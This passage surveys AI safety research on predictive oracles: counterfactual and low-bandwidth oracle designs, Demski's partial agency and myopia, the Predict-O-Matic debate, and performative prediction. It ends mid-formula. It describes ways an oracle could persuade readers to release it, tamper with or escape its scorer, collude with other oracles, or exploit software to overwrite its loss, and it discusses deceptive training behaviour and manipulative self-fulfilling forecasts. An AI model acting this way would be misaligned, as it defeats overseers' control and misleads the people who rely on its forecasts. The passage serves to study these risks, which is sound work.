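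Armstrong doubted that a simple system that extends past patterns would find such a forecast. But a predictor might gradually learn which ordinary forecasts are most likely to make themselves come true, and so become skilled at influencing people. One commenter objected that a naive predictor's training data would contain no examples of this. That is true only until the data includes what happened after people read the predictor's forecasts.

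### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle keeps those outcomes out of the score. It works as follows:

1. Someone asks about a quantity F that a machine can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o, which nobody sees yet.
3. A random device decides whether an "erasure event" E happens. The probability of erasure, ε, is small.
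4. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives zero reward and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome, measures F and rewards the oracle with a proper score S(F, o).

The reward is therefore

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is ε times the expected score in the erased cases. In those cases the answer cannot affect F, because nobody has read it, so the condition that makes a proper scoring rule reward honesty holds again. The oracle does best by reporting what it expects F to be if nobody reads the answer.

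Suppose the newspaper with the bank forecast uses a counterfactual oracle, with an erasure probability of 1%. If the newspaper prints no forecast, the chance of a run is 20%. Under the quadratic score, the oracle's expected rewards are:

| Oracle's answer | Expected score if erased | Reward if read | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.66 | 0 | 0.0066 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0 | 0.0068 |
| 90% | −0.30 | 0 | −0.0030 |

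A printed forecast of 90% would be correct, but the oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero. Its answer is scored only in the 1% of cases when it is erased. Depositors then never see the forecast, the chance of a run stays at 20%, and an answer of 90% scores badly. A message that would persuade its reader to release the oracle also fails, because nobody reads it in the cases that are scored. Changing the erasure probability, ε, multiplies every expected reward by the same factor, so it doesn't change which answer is best. But the oracle must not be able to influence the random device that triggers erasures. A good answer gets a reward above zero only after an erasure, so the oracle could raise its expected reward by making erasures more likely.

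Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When nobody sees the forecast, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i. When people do see it, the profit is 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from cases where its forecast was erased, and its error in those cases fell to zero. It still made errors when people saw the forecast. For example, it forecast a profit of 6 for company 20, which made 7.8 once people saw that forecast.

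The self-confirming forecast for that company is 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. A forecaster who had to be right after publication would therefore have to raise the company's profit by 75%. The counterfactual oracle's forecast raises profit by 30% and turns out to be wrong, but no reward depends on its effect on profit.

### A short list of permitted answers

The low-bandwidth oracle, the other design in the same paper, picks each answer from a fixed list, and people read every answer. Its designers limit the list to answers, such as "yes" and "no", that they believe could not lead to the oracle's release. The reward depends on what happens after people have acted on the answer. To find next week's best-performing share out of 100, the designers could let the oracle name one and then give it a reward of 1 if that share comes first, 0 if it comes last, and a value in between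 for any other rank.

This design can also handle questions whose answers are hard to check directly. A funder deciding which research project to support can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random. The funder then rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice did, by whatever standard the funder chooses.

The safety of the list depends on rewarding each answer separately. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to five bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If the designers can't check either half alone, the two oracles could produce a ten-bit message that nobody has vetted, and both would be rewarded if it got them released.

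A short list of possible answers leaves little room for persuasive text, but it doesn't prevent self-fulfilling answers. For example, investors may buy whichever share the oracle names. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend the design for questions where announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it, because then, they write, it is "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it".

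The bank forecast is one of these bad cases. If the newspaper's oracle could answer only 10%, 60% or 90%, every answer it could give would be honest, but it could still choose whether a run was likely. Even limiting it to yes or no could leave it with that choice.

### Forecasts for a world that nobody lives in

The counterfactual oracle avoids the choice among fixed points because it forecasts only what happens when nobody reads its answer. Its forecast may therefore not match what happens once people read it. In the wheat example, the oracle would forecast the undisturbed price of 120, but the actual price would be 80. A farmer who understood the design could treat 120 as the price without a forecast and then work out how other farmers would respond to it. But that calculation is hard, and it is quite possibly the one the farmer wanted the oracle to do.

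This kind of error is welcome in warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle to identify future risks want self-defeating predictions. The health agency had no correct public forecast available, but a counterfactual oracle would give it the 80% figure that triggers its vaccination campaign. The agency might prefer a forecast conditional on its decision, which would show both figures.

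Erasing a forecast can also change how people behave. If the newspaper prints a forecast every Monday, depositors may find a blank space alarming. Suppose the chance of a run would be 20% if the newspaper had never published forecasts, but is 40% when the expected forecast is missing. The oracle would then forecast 40% every week. A commenter on *Predicting perverse donors* stated the general condition that people must not act too strangely when they find themselves in the counterfactual world.

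Other oracles cause a similar problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that nobody may ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. Rival newspapers with their own oracles would have this problem even if they followed the rule, because when one erases its forecast, the others' forecasts are still in print and influence the outcome its oracle learns from. To avoid this, all the newspapers would have to erase their forecasts at the same time.

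Some questions cannot be scored when the answer is erased. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment whenever the answer is erased. A question about the climate in 2100 could not be scored until 2100. When Armstrong ran a $1,000 contest for good oracle questions in 2019, he reminded entrants that every question needed an automated way to check the answer.

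Rare erasures also slow down learning. An oracle that answers one question a week with ε at 1% gets a score about once every two years. *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, a forum discussion, adds that the zero scores in between could lead a learning system to treat good answers as failures. One reply was to train the predictor in advance on existing data and skip learning after published answers, so that the erased cases would only need to keep it up to date. This is close to ordinary machine learning, as the title of *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* suggests. Paul Christiano describes the same mechanism in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, where people label a random subset of cases after the system has dealt with them. The system can't tell in advance which cases will be labeled, so it can't behave well only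 in those.

The sharpest disagreement in the forum discussion was over the automatic scorer. A very capable oracle might tamper with it, or copy itself elsewhere before shutting down, and people could not check the erased answers because they had agreed not to look. The reply was that the scorer can be extremely simple, since it only has to store the answer, record the outcome separately and compute the distance between them. This is fairly convincing when the answer is one number, but less so when it is a long text that takes judgement to grade. Armstrong and O'Rourke also assume an oracle that maximises its reward for the current question. They don't show that training would produce one, and an oracle whose objective also included the success of its later versions might still have an incentive to escape.

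Even if all of this worked, the choice of question would affect events. Suppose two towns each face an 80% chance of an outbreak without a vaccination campaign, and the health agency asks the oracle about only one of them. Only that town gets a campaign. The oracle had no reward for helping either town, but whoever picked the question determined which one got the vaccines.

### Asking about a world without AI

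Sometimes the user wants to know what would happen if nobody read the oracle's answer. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions for the counterfactual oracle had it predict what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. A research team could promise to spend a year on a problem whenever the answer was erased, and ask the oracle to predict the team's final report. With ε at 1%, the team would have to do the work for one question in a hundred on average, and could read the prediction the rest of the time.

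In 2019, Byrnes proposed a more radical version, which was to ask how a person would most likely find a cure for Alzheimer's disease in a world without AGI (AI with broadly human-level abilities). A system can answer this without accounting for the effects of its own answer. The no-AGI condition also excludes the influence of other advanced oracles. Byrnes expected that a method a person might have found would be less alien than one an AI devised.

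He wanted an AI that did not reason about the consequences of its output. In his view, any system that chose its output partly for its effects was a goal-seeking agent, even if its only goal was to answer the question, so people would have to make sure it understood that goal as they did. He therefore didn't want a predictor that looked for self-fulfilling forecasts, since it would have to work out how people would react to each one.

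Nobody can score the answer to Byrnes's question. An erasure produces a real case in which nobody read the forecast, but no one can remove every advanced AI from the world and wait to see what people discover. The answer therefore depends entirely on the predictor's model of a world that doesn't exist. The design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* also relies on a model. Its erasures happen only inside the model that the system uses for planning, so users never lose an answer, but a flawed model could give them a wrong one.

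Careful wording of the question also can't guarantee how the system arrives at its answer. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes a predictor that has no detailed model of its own workings and represents itself only from the outside, as something whose predictions always seem to come true. If it began to lean towards predicting a crash, it would have a reason to consider the crash more likely. Developers can instead try to change what training optimises, for example with a stop-gradient, which treats the path from answer to outcome as a constant.

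## Partial agency and the Predict-O-Matic story, 2019

Abram Demski suspected that the pattern behind stop-gradients, optimising through some channels while ignoring others, also appears in games, evolution and the ordinary pursuit of truth. In the six-post series *Partial Agency*, Demski (2019) took apart his own concept of agency. He described the opening essay, also called *Partial Agency*, as very rough intuitions, and much of the argument about it took place in the comments.

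### Changing beliefs to fit the world

Suppose a woman believes that a shop is open and finds it locked. She could remove the mismatch by changing her belief, or by breaking in and serving customers. The error is zero either way, so measuring it can't distinguish the two. But someone who wants the truth adjusts only the belief. Demski calls this "directionality". Values work in the opposite direction, since people who dislike the state of the world usually try to change it rather than their tastes.

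He saw the same restriction elsewhere. A full agent would use every channel of influence it had. A machine that lets people press its off button, although it could achieve more by stopping them, leaves one unused, and so does an agent that cares only about today.

Demski had long assumed that capable agents would eventually become full agents, because an agent that ignores a way to influence the world gets less of what it wants. Trying to engineer partial agency therefore looked to him like working against immense pressure. By 2019 he was less sure, because partial agency seemed to be everywhere in nature and was what one would want for beliefs. Even a full agent needs accurate beliefs to get anything done, so some part of it has to track the world without trying to change it.

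### Myopia, stop-gradients and Nash equilibrium

Two other AI safety researchers had their own names for the phenomenon. Evan Hubinger called it myopia and Scott Garrabrant called it stop-gradients.

Dakara and Demski write in a wiki entry on myopia that a perfectly myopic AI would optimise only for the current query and would not try to influence future outcomes.

In the stop-gradient description, Demski writes the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, as l(w, w*), where w and w* both stand for the same network weights. The first covers the weights' effect through a legitimate channel, such as the quality of the current answer, and the second covers their effect through any other channel. Ordinary calculus would count both effects, but a stop-gradient counts only the first. The system therefore chooses its next step as if w* were fixed, even though taking the step changes w*.

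Game theory makes the same odd move. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best reply to what the others are doing. Demski writes this as

a* = argmaxₐ f(a, a*)

Here f is the player's payoff, a is the strategy the player is considering, and a* is the strategy the other players expect and have already responded to. The player chooses the best a while holding a* fixed, and in equilibrium a equals a*.

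His example is chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose a driver gets 1 for going straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving while the other goes straight, 0 if both swerve, and −10 for a crash. In one equilibrium, each driver goes straight 10% of the time. If the other driver's 10% is fixed, both choices average −0.1, so neither driver has a reason to change. But suppose the other driver can learn what the first one tends to do. If the first goes straight 20% of the time, the other does best by always swerving, and the first now averages 0.2. A driver known to always go straight averages 1. A driver who plays the equilibrium strategy misses these gains by ignoring how a reputation changes the opponent's behaviour.

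### Why would partial optimisation last?

Selection processes such as evolution, markets and machine learning favour whatever scores well. If a system could score better through a forbidden channel, the process should favour systems that use it, even if nobody intended it. A process that counted only some channels could not detect the use of others, so it is hard to see how it could prevent that use. Demski called this the partial agency paradox.

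Demski proposed that selection processes encourage partial agency by default, and that nobody knows how to train full agency. He thought it was a mistake to start from a full optimiser and add rewards balanced to make it indifferent to some channel, because indifference in the selection process does not produce indifference in the agents it selects.

His reason was that learning depends on repetition. A learner has to face roughly the same situation many times and get feedback on each attempt, which divides its experience into episodes. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, can take later rewards into account, but it usually gives less weight to distant ones. Rewards far enough in the future then count for so little that they are effectively in another episode.

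In evolution, partial selection can harm a whole species. For example, a gene might make its carriers give off a gas that harms every member of the species, but harms carriers slightly less. Carriers would leave more offspring than non-carriers, so the gene would spread while the population shrank. Selection depends on the difference between carriers and non-carriers, not on the gene's effect on the total population.

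### A forecast that makes the next question easy

Demski's main argument about predictors concerns supervised learning, where a system is trained on questions paired with correct answers. He asked whether training would teach a system to give a worse answer to one question to make a later question easier.

Suppose that every Monday someone asks a predictor for the chance of rain on Saturday, which is always 50%. On Tuesday they ask for the chance that Saturday's outdoor concert will go ahead. The organisers cancel if Monday's forecast was above 60%. Otherwise they decide on grounds that nobody can foresee, and the chance is 50%. Using the quadratic score, the predictor can expect the following:

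| Monday's forecast | Score on Monday's question | Score on Tuesday's question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 70% (exaggerated) | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.42 |

The exaggeration lowers the predictor's score by 0.08 on Monday. It also guarantees that the organisers will cancel, so the predictor can answer Tuesday's question with certainty and gain 0.50. A system that maximised its total score would exaggerate every week.

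After each question, gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, computes how a small change in each weight would have changed the score on that question, rather than the total, given the outcome that occurred. Suppose one weight raises Monday's forecast above the honest 50% by an amount x and does nothing else. On Monday's question, this lowers the expected score by 2x², so training pushes x down. On Tuesday's question, the data already include the cancellation. Changing x would not change Tuesday's answer, so the weight gets no credit for making the question easy.

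If each update moves x by one-twentieth of the slope of the score, x shrinks by a fifth each week on average. Monday's forecast falls from 70% to 66%, 62.8%, 60.2% and 58.2%, at which point the organisers stop cancelling. Training has thus removed a strategy that increased the predictor's reward. Reinforcement learning that credited Monday's forecast with Tuesday's reward would have compared 1.42 with 1.00 and kept the strategy.

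There is an exception, which Demski considered fragile, if the same weight happens to control both answers. Suppose that at full strength the weight moves Monday's forecast from 50% to 70% and Tuesday's from 50% to zero, with proportional changes at lower strengths. The weight now improves Tuesday's score by helping to predict the cancellation. Starting from full strength, training settles on forecasts of about 67% on Monday and 7% on Tuesday, and the organisers keep cancelling.

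But this changes if another weight affects only Tuesday's answer. That weight can learn to predict the cancellation without incurring a penalty on Monday. As it does, the shared weight improves Tuesday's answer less and less, so Monday's penalty gradually shrinks the shared weight until the cancellations stop. Demski compares weights like the second one to parasites, because they benefit from the manipulation without helping to sustain it.

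Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, proposed a simpler explanation. He argued that training algorithms treat each example as an independent draw from the same source, so they cannot represent one answer affecting the next question. Demski agreed at first but later decided that independence was not the explanation. His counterexample was Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer could run, favours simple ones, and reweights them all by how well they predict. It doesn't assume that examples are independent, but hypotheses that manipulate outcomes still lose out to others.

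The concert example shows why. Suppose a manipulative hypothesis has 99% of the weight and forecasts a 70% chance of rain every Monday. An honest hypothesis has the other 1%, forecasts 50% on Monday, and gives the same forecast as the manipulative one on Tuesday. The published forecast is the weighted average of the two. Under the logarithmic score, the honest hypothesis's weight grows by about 9% relative to the manipulative one's in a typical week. After about 53 weeks the weights are equal, the published Monday forecast has fallen to 60%, and the organisers no longer cancel.

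One commenter suggested that evolutionary algorithms, which keep the best performers from a population of models, would reward such long-range tricks. He withdrew the argument in November 2019. If one model makes next week's question easier, every model in the population benefits, including those that sacrificed nothing.

Demski did not claim that this rules out an inner optimiser, meaning a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach some objective. If one coherent structure both manipulated the data and exploited the results, freeloaders might lack the information to compete with it. An inner optimiser could also give short-sighted answers throughout training while having a far-sighted objective. *Open Problems with Myopia* adds that even a short-sighted objective can lead to far-sighted actions. An agent that cannot tell whether it is still in training might deceive its trainers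 because, given that uncertainty, it expects to gain more than it loses.

### The channel from an answer to its own outcome

The rain forecast in the concert example changes something other than the rain, whereas the newspaper's bank forecast changes the event it will be scored on. Demski's argument does not rule out this second kind of influence, because the benefit comes on the same question as the answer that caused it. A system that cares only about the current question therefore has good reason to take that benefit into account.

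The difference matters when the predictor chooses among the bank's three honest forecasts. Its expected quadratic score is 0.82 if it prints 10% or 90%, but only 0.52 if it prints 60%. A perfectly myopic predictor that modeled how readers respond to its forecasts would therefore have an incentive to avoid 60%, even if it planned nothing beyond the current forecast. In the comments on the essay, Demski accepted that his three descriptions were not equivalent and that myopia might be a weaker condition than directionality.

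A literal stop-gradient can close this channel too, in that training no longer credits the predictor for moving the outcome, but the forecast can still move it. Suppose the newspaper prints a 65% chance of a bank run, and the actual chance then becomes 66%. A learner that treats the 66% as fixed raises its next forecast to match, which scares depositors further, and this repeats until the forecast reaches 90%. A learner that also accounted for the depositors' reaction when reducing the mismatch would go down to 60%, because near 65% a higher forecast widens the gap. The first learner, the partial optimiser, therefore ends up printing the forecast that ruins the bank, even though training never favoured the run.

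A predictor that ignores a channel of influence has one less reason to choose a particular forecast. Whether the result is harmless depends on the reaction function and the starting point.

### The Predict-O-Matic

Demski turned these problems into a story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, posted on 15 October 2019. The Predict-O-Matic is an imagined machine that answers questions about the future, and people in the story act on their Predict-O-Matics' predictions. Demski pictured its training as basically gradient descent.

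At one point an engineer considers how the machine should handle an observation that depends on its own prediction. He reasons that the answer to a question isn't really separate from the observation the machine expects, so the probability of the observation given the prediction is the probability of an event given itself, which is always one. This reasoning fails because if the machine treats its answer as the event itself, every answer it considers looks certain to come true, and the calculation doesn't favour any of them.

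Two days later, John Maxwell (2019) replied in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that the machine would not have its prediction until it finished computing it, so it could not treat the prediction as given. Demski answered that a machine can still become fairly predictable to itself and may have good estimates of what it will announce, even if they are imperfect and keep shifting.

Their exchange distinguishes several ways in which an honest machine might steer events. The simplest requires no strategy. Demski imagines a man who often asks the machine what he is going to do, and who tends to do whatever it predicts if he can see how. The machine's early forecasts make his behaviour a little more regular. It learns the new pattern, its forecasts get firmer, and he becomes more regular still. This process leads to a self-fulfilling prediction, even though neither the man nor the learning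 algorithm is searching for one. If the machine comes to anticipate this process, it may predict the final pattern straight away.

A machine will also favour whichever future is easiest to forecast if it explicitly searches for fixed points and picks the one with the best expected score. Demski thought that this kind of search gave a machine "handles" for optimising the world that its designers would have to deal with, if only by having it choose a fixed point at random. Without such a search, the machine might still drift to a fixed point, or it might keep giving inconsistent answers forever.

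He also listed a less obvious failure, in which the machine disrupts arrangements that depend on shared expectations. Money, for example, has value partly because everyone expects it to keep its value. A machine with a general tendency towards self-fulfilling predictions might settle on different predictions from the ones society already relies on.

The remaining mechanism operates inside the machine. A predictor may contain many competing hypotheses or subnetworks, and training may favour one that gains influence through the consequences of its output, even when this makes the machine as a whole less accurate.

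### Prediction without self-awareness

Maxwell thought that a machine with no special awareness of itself would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. He called such a predictor a dualist. Its model of the world might include a device called the Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate forecasts, but it would treat that device like any other object. Looking for a fixed point, a prediction that stays correct once it is published, seemed to him to need an extra step. A famous stock analyst might check whether publishing a column would make it wrong, and then search for one that would still be right, but plain prediction does not include that check. Maxwell had still thought of one way a dualist machine could go wrong, and he offered $100 to the first commenter who clearly explained this or any other failure.

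Hubinger disputed the premise. He argued that training tends to favour simple models, and that a model that has to predict its own behaviour would store the same information twice, once in the part that makes predictions and again in its model of the world. Using one copy for both would be simpler, and would amount to the model recognising itself. Maxwell replied that a system doesn't automatically know how it works, just as having a brain doesn't make someone a neuroscientist. Hubinger answered that people still have good models of themselves without knowing much about neurons. They did not reach agreement. Hubinger's argument requires training data that makes a self-model useful, which is likely for a widely read predictor but not for one trained only on old weather records.

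Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, argued that training would favour fixed points whether or not the machine began with a concept of itself. If the machine makes forecasts and then learns from the results, models whose forecasts come true will replace the others. Maxwell had been thinking of training on a fixed set of past questions and outcomes, where no prediction can change the data. Finnveden accepted that a machine trained this way and then frozen would probably not search for fixed points. He considered further training on live forecasts closer to reinforcement learning, though a developer might still think of it as supervised learning. Researchers later ran experiments on training with live forecasts.

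The prize went to a commenter called Bunthut, who described a machine with a crude and sinister model of itself. Suppose the model represents the machine as a box on the desk that always makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. A user asks the machine how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. That depends on how hard the user works to protect the records, which depends on the machine's answer. The machine calculates that the box would give the lowest self-fulfilling probability, because people who distrust digital records use more paper, and so more paperclips. That probability would be correct once given, so the machine gives it.

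The machine is only predicting what a certain box will say. It does not want paperclips, and it never simulates itself in detail. Its crude self-model is accurate because the machine acts on it, so its forecasts keep confirming the model. The example doesn't explain where such a self-model would come from, and many others would be just as stable. But it shows that a predictor can behave as if it had a goal when the goal exists only in its self-model.

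Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, went further than the prize-winning comment by describing several routes to a fixed point that need no self-awareness. One starts from a belief that a famous, very accurate predictor exists. A system might build its forecast like a story, revising any part that seems implausible. A story in which the predictor is wrong seems implausible, so the system changes the prediction to match the events. It then changes the events to match how people would react to the new prediction, and so on until the prediction and the events agree. Maxwell admitted in the comments that this might not always work, since each revision can undo the previous one, as happened with the wheat forecast. He still thought a good search would tend to end at a fixed point, because a consistent story is among the most plausible available.

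Nested simulations are another route. A predictor that simulates itself must also simulate its own simulation, and so on until an inner copy runs out of computing power and crashes. The copy above it then forecasts what happens if no prediction appears. The next copy up forecasts how people would react to that forecast, and each further layer does the same with the forecast below it. This can happen even if the outermost predictor doesn't recognise itself, as long as it simulates something that simulates itself. In the bank example, suppose the chance of a run is 20% if no forecast is printed. The layers would produce 20%, 15.8%, 12.9% and 11.3%, approaching 10%. If the chance without a forecast were 70%, the forecasts would climb towards 90%. The rule that selects between 10% and 90% is an accident of where the chain broke off, but it still helps determine whether the bank survives.

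Repeating a question can have the same effect. Operators might keep asking it because the answer changes each time, and stop when the answer stays the same. Two predictors that know nothing about themselves could also produce this effect if each received the other's latest forecast. As a remedy, Maxwell suggested asking what would happen if people ignored the forecast and every other superhuman predictor, and then asking separately about each action they might take.

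The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed the simplest model. A machine predicting something as long as a speech can't list a probability for every possible text, and the single most likely text may be atypical, so she assumed that the machine samples one outcome from its estimated probabilities. Her model has only two outcomes, A and B. If the machine announces A, A happens 99% of the time, and if it announces B, B always happens. The machine estimates how often each outcome occurs and samples at those rates, without accounting for the effect of its announcements.

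If the machine announces B in half of all rounds, B occurs in 50.5% of them, so the machine raises its estimate and announces B slightly more often. If it refitted its estimate to each new batch of results, the share of A would fall by 1% per batch and halve after about 69 batches. Kosoy claims that the machine ends up predicting B essentially all the time. Announcements of A would have been right 99% of the time, but announcements of B fulfil themselves one percentage point more often, which is enough to eliminate A. The machine does this without searching, modelling itself or preferring B.

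### A model that cares about the recorded loss

Wei Dai, commenting on Demski's essay, objected that a system might lower its loss without predicting better. Training could produce an inner optimiser whose goal is a low value in the memory that stores the loss. It would give good answers to a very wide range of questions in pursuit of that goal, so training would not select against it. Once capable enough, though, it might output a string that exploits a software flaw, take over the computer and overwrite the stored loss or the correct answer. It could do this within a single question, so myopia would not prevent it.

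Hubinger thought this was possible but said he would be very surprised to see it. He expected inner optimisers to pursue goals that are simple, quick to compute and easy to define from their inputs. Evolution gave animals an aversion to pain rather than a desire to spread their DNA, because even representing DNA takes a sophisticated model of the world. A memory cell that holds the loss is similarly hard to represent. Dai replied that with varied enough data the simpler goals would score worse, so further training should eventually favour the goal that matches the loss exactly. He also thought training might first produce something else, such as a model that behaves well only to get through training.

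*Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021) defines incentive more exactly. A behaviour is incentivised if doing a little of it improves a model's score a little, and doing more improves it further. The post argues that training does not encourage a predictor to "break the fourth wall" in this sense, though it does tend to encourage deception by models with goals of their own. Half of a software exploit does not improve the score, so gradient descent has no gradient to follow towards the full exploit. This is a good reason to doubt that training would build the exploit step by step, but it is a weaker reply to Dai's scenario, in which the model acquires the goal early through good answers and works out the exploit later by reasoning.

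Another commenter described how a sound goal might drift. A system that aims at accurate answers might later learn that a certain memory location stores the correct ones. Because the memory's contents always match the accurate answers, the system's model of the world links the two, and its goal could spread from accuracy to the contents of the memory. Whether this happens depends on how the system represents its goals, which nobody had specified. Demski agreed that Hubinger was probably right about how likely all this was, but wanted a theory of partial agency to account for the possibility.

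### Agents among the hypotheses

Kosoy also remarked of the Predict-O-Matic that some hypotheses inside a predictor might be agents with goals. A weather hypothesis could contain a model of a person who forecasts the weather accurately to be trusted. As long as its forecasts match those of the honest hypothesis, evidence doesn't change their relative probability. If the honest one starts out a thousand times more probable, it stays that way, and a machine that samples from its hypotheses will use the agent for about one in a thousand answers.

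The agent could behave impeccably until one of its answers could have an irreversible effect. The machine would lower the agent's probability if that answer proved false, though perhaps too late to matter, and raise it if the answer made itself true. Kosoy cited an argument by Paul Christiano for expecting such hypotheses in a very powerful predictor. Such a predictor might consider the possibility that its observations come from a simulation run by another intelligence, and work out what that intelligence would want it to predict. Agents that exist only in the predictor's reasoning could thereby influence its answers.

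This mechanism works only if the predictor gives simulation hypotheses enough probability to affect its predictions and can work out what whoever runs the simulation would want. A small model can do neither. Kosoy's argument still shows that accuracy on past questions cannot guarantee good behaviour on the next one, since the agent and the honest hypothesis have identical records.

In February 2020 Demski described a failure that doesn't require such sophistication, which he called Bayesian evolving to extinction. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, raises the probability of a hypothesis that predicted events better than its competitors. Suppose each hypothesis can also write to a diagnostic log that people read. A message that made the world easier to predict would help every hypothesis equally, so it wouldn't raise the probability of the one that wrote it. That hypothesis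 would gain much more probability if its message caused a strange event that only it had predicted.

Suppose one hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.1%. Its output causes an event to which it gave 90% and all the others gave 1%. This multiplies its odds against the rest by 90, raising its probability to about 8%. A second such event raises it to about 89%. The machine as a whole gave both events a low probability, yet the hypothesis that caused them gained ground on its competitors. Demski compared this to a prediction market on the deaths of public figures, which would pay anyone who caused a death that other traders thought unlikely.

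A reader objected that a hypothesis is a fixed set of predictions and can't want anything. Demski agreed that "want" was shorthand. In a working system, a hypothesis may be a piece of code with several outputs, and hypotheses whose outputs have this effect gain weight regardless of their content. He also said the log isn't essential, because predictions that influence events can serve the same purpose, though less cleanly.

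This result is the opposite of the usual worry that a predictor will make the world dull and easy to forecast. The direction depends on how training scores predictions, because a single model scored on its own accuracy gains from predictable events, while hypotheses scored against each other gain from events that the others predict badly. Gradient descent adjusts one network, so it more closely resembles the first case. But some researchers think a large network works like a collection of subnetworks and that training strengthens the best ones, in which case the second might apply too. Demski offered this as an analogy and did not claim to have shown it in real networks.

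### Room for goals in reflexive predictions

Even without bad hypotheses, a predictor that can determine the outcomes of its own reflexive predictions can still choose between equally accurate answers. Suppose it faces 20 questions, each with two answers that are equally honest and score equally well. There are more than a million ways to answer all of them. Because the score ranks these equally, it doesn't influence which one the predictor gives. If something inside the predictor consistently prefers one kind of future, that preference could guide all 20 answers without lowering its score.

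Choosing the least committal answer doesn't fully remove this freedom, because the predictor accounts for the fact that its answer will help make itself true. One could ask for the forecast it would give if it assumed it had no influence, but this is the counterfactual oracle again, and its forecasts may be wrong once people read them.

Hubinger wanted a model whose objective depends only on its output and never on what the output causes. Such a model might still make self-fulfilling predictions, but he wasn't very concerned about this as long as nothing deceptive was choosing among them. Demski worried that one can rewrite any goal about the world as a goal about outputs, by giving each output the value of its expected results. Hubinger therefore specified that the objective must not be calculated using those results. This excludes a model that prefers a bank run, but the bank can still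 fail if the model arrives at 90% by accident.

### A concept its author called confused

Demski ended the original essay by conceding that partial agency was "probably confused". Dividing agents into partial and full is crude. It seems odd to call an agent partial because it declines to tamper with its own reward signal, or because it cares more about today than tomorrow. Shah doubted that the division was useful at all. He preferred to distinguish what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means, such as accurate beliefs. He also expected that a system able to reason about its situation would move towards full agency if it was really trying to maximise something about the world's whole history. Demski replied that training can encourage partial agency only while the rules of the game remain intact, and that a clever enough agent might change them.

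He then tried to define myopia more precisely. Let fₙ(i) be the weight that decision n gives to reward i. In a perfectly myopic system, each decision gives all the weight to its own reward, so fₙ(i) is 1 when i equals n and 0 otherwise. More generally, a system is myopic if its decisions don't all use the same weights. In the concert example, Monday's decision gives no weight to Tuesday's score, while Tuesday's decision gives it full weight.

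Under this definition, a myopic system won't sacrifice one answer for another, but Demski recognised that such a system could still choose self-fulfilling predictions strategically, since each one raises the score of the decision that produced it. He therefore also tried describing myopia as a failure to take improvements that would benefit some decisions and harm none. This covers self-fulfilling predictions but describes only what a myopic system doesn't do. He conjectured that no training procedure could produce a system that learned to take every such improvement, but immediately questioned this because agents often have an incentive to make their own decisions more consistent.

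A reader complained in a comment that they still couldn't tell what myopia meant. Demski replied that he had been using the word as a focus for investigation. He thought any definition, including his own, was likely to be too hasty, and said he had coined "partial agency" partly so that people would not mistake it for something better defined.

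## Retraining on a world that the predictor has changed, from 2020

Companies often retrain a model on recent data when its predictions become less accurate. If the model changed that data, the new model will change it again, creating a loop. Perdomo and colleagues analysed this loop in 2020 and defined two standards for judging a model in it. One counts the model's influence on outcomes and the other holds that influence fixed, which is close to the distinction Demski was trying to draw.

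### Two meanings of the best model

A model has adjustable numbers, called parameters, written together as θ. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results once someone deploys the model with those parameters. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on an example z. Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk of a model as its average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) for z drawn from D(θ)

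A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. This compares each model on the data it would produce, so a model can have a lower risk because it makes outcomes easier to predict. A model θ* is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on data from D(θ*). This compares every model on the same data, so no model can lower its loss by changing outcomes.

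The stable forecast and the performatively optimal forecast can differ even when only one honest forecast exists. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same numbers work for a loan. Suppose 60% of a group of borrowers default when a lender's model puts their risk at 50%, and each further point of predicted risk adds a quarter of a point to the default rate through higher interest. The stable forecast is 63.3%, which is also the resulting default rate. The performatively optimal forecast under squared error is 70%, although only 65% then default. Overstating the risk adds some error, but it moves the default rate further from 50%, where outcomes are hardest to predict, so the average loss falls from 0.232 to 0.230.

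For probability forecasts scored by a strictly proper rule, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, the performatively stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. The bank therefore has three of them:

| Printed chance of a run | Resulting chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

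The performatively optimal forecast is 100%. It is not honest, and it is the worst possible forecast for the depositors.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues call the simplest form of retraining repeated risk minimisation. The developer deploys a model, collects the data that follow, finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on those data, deploys the new model and repeats. They proved that this converges to a unique stable point if

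ε < γ / β

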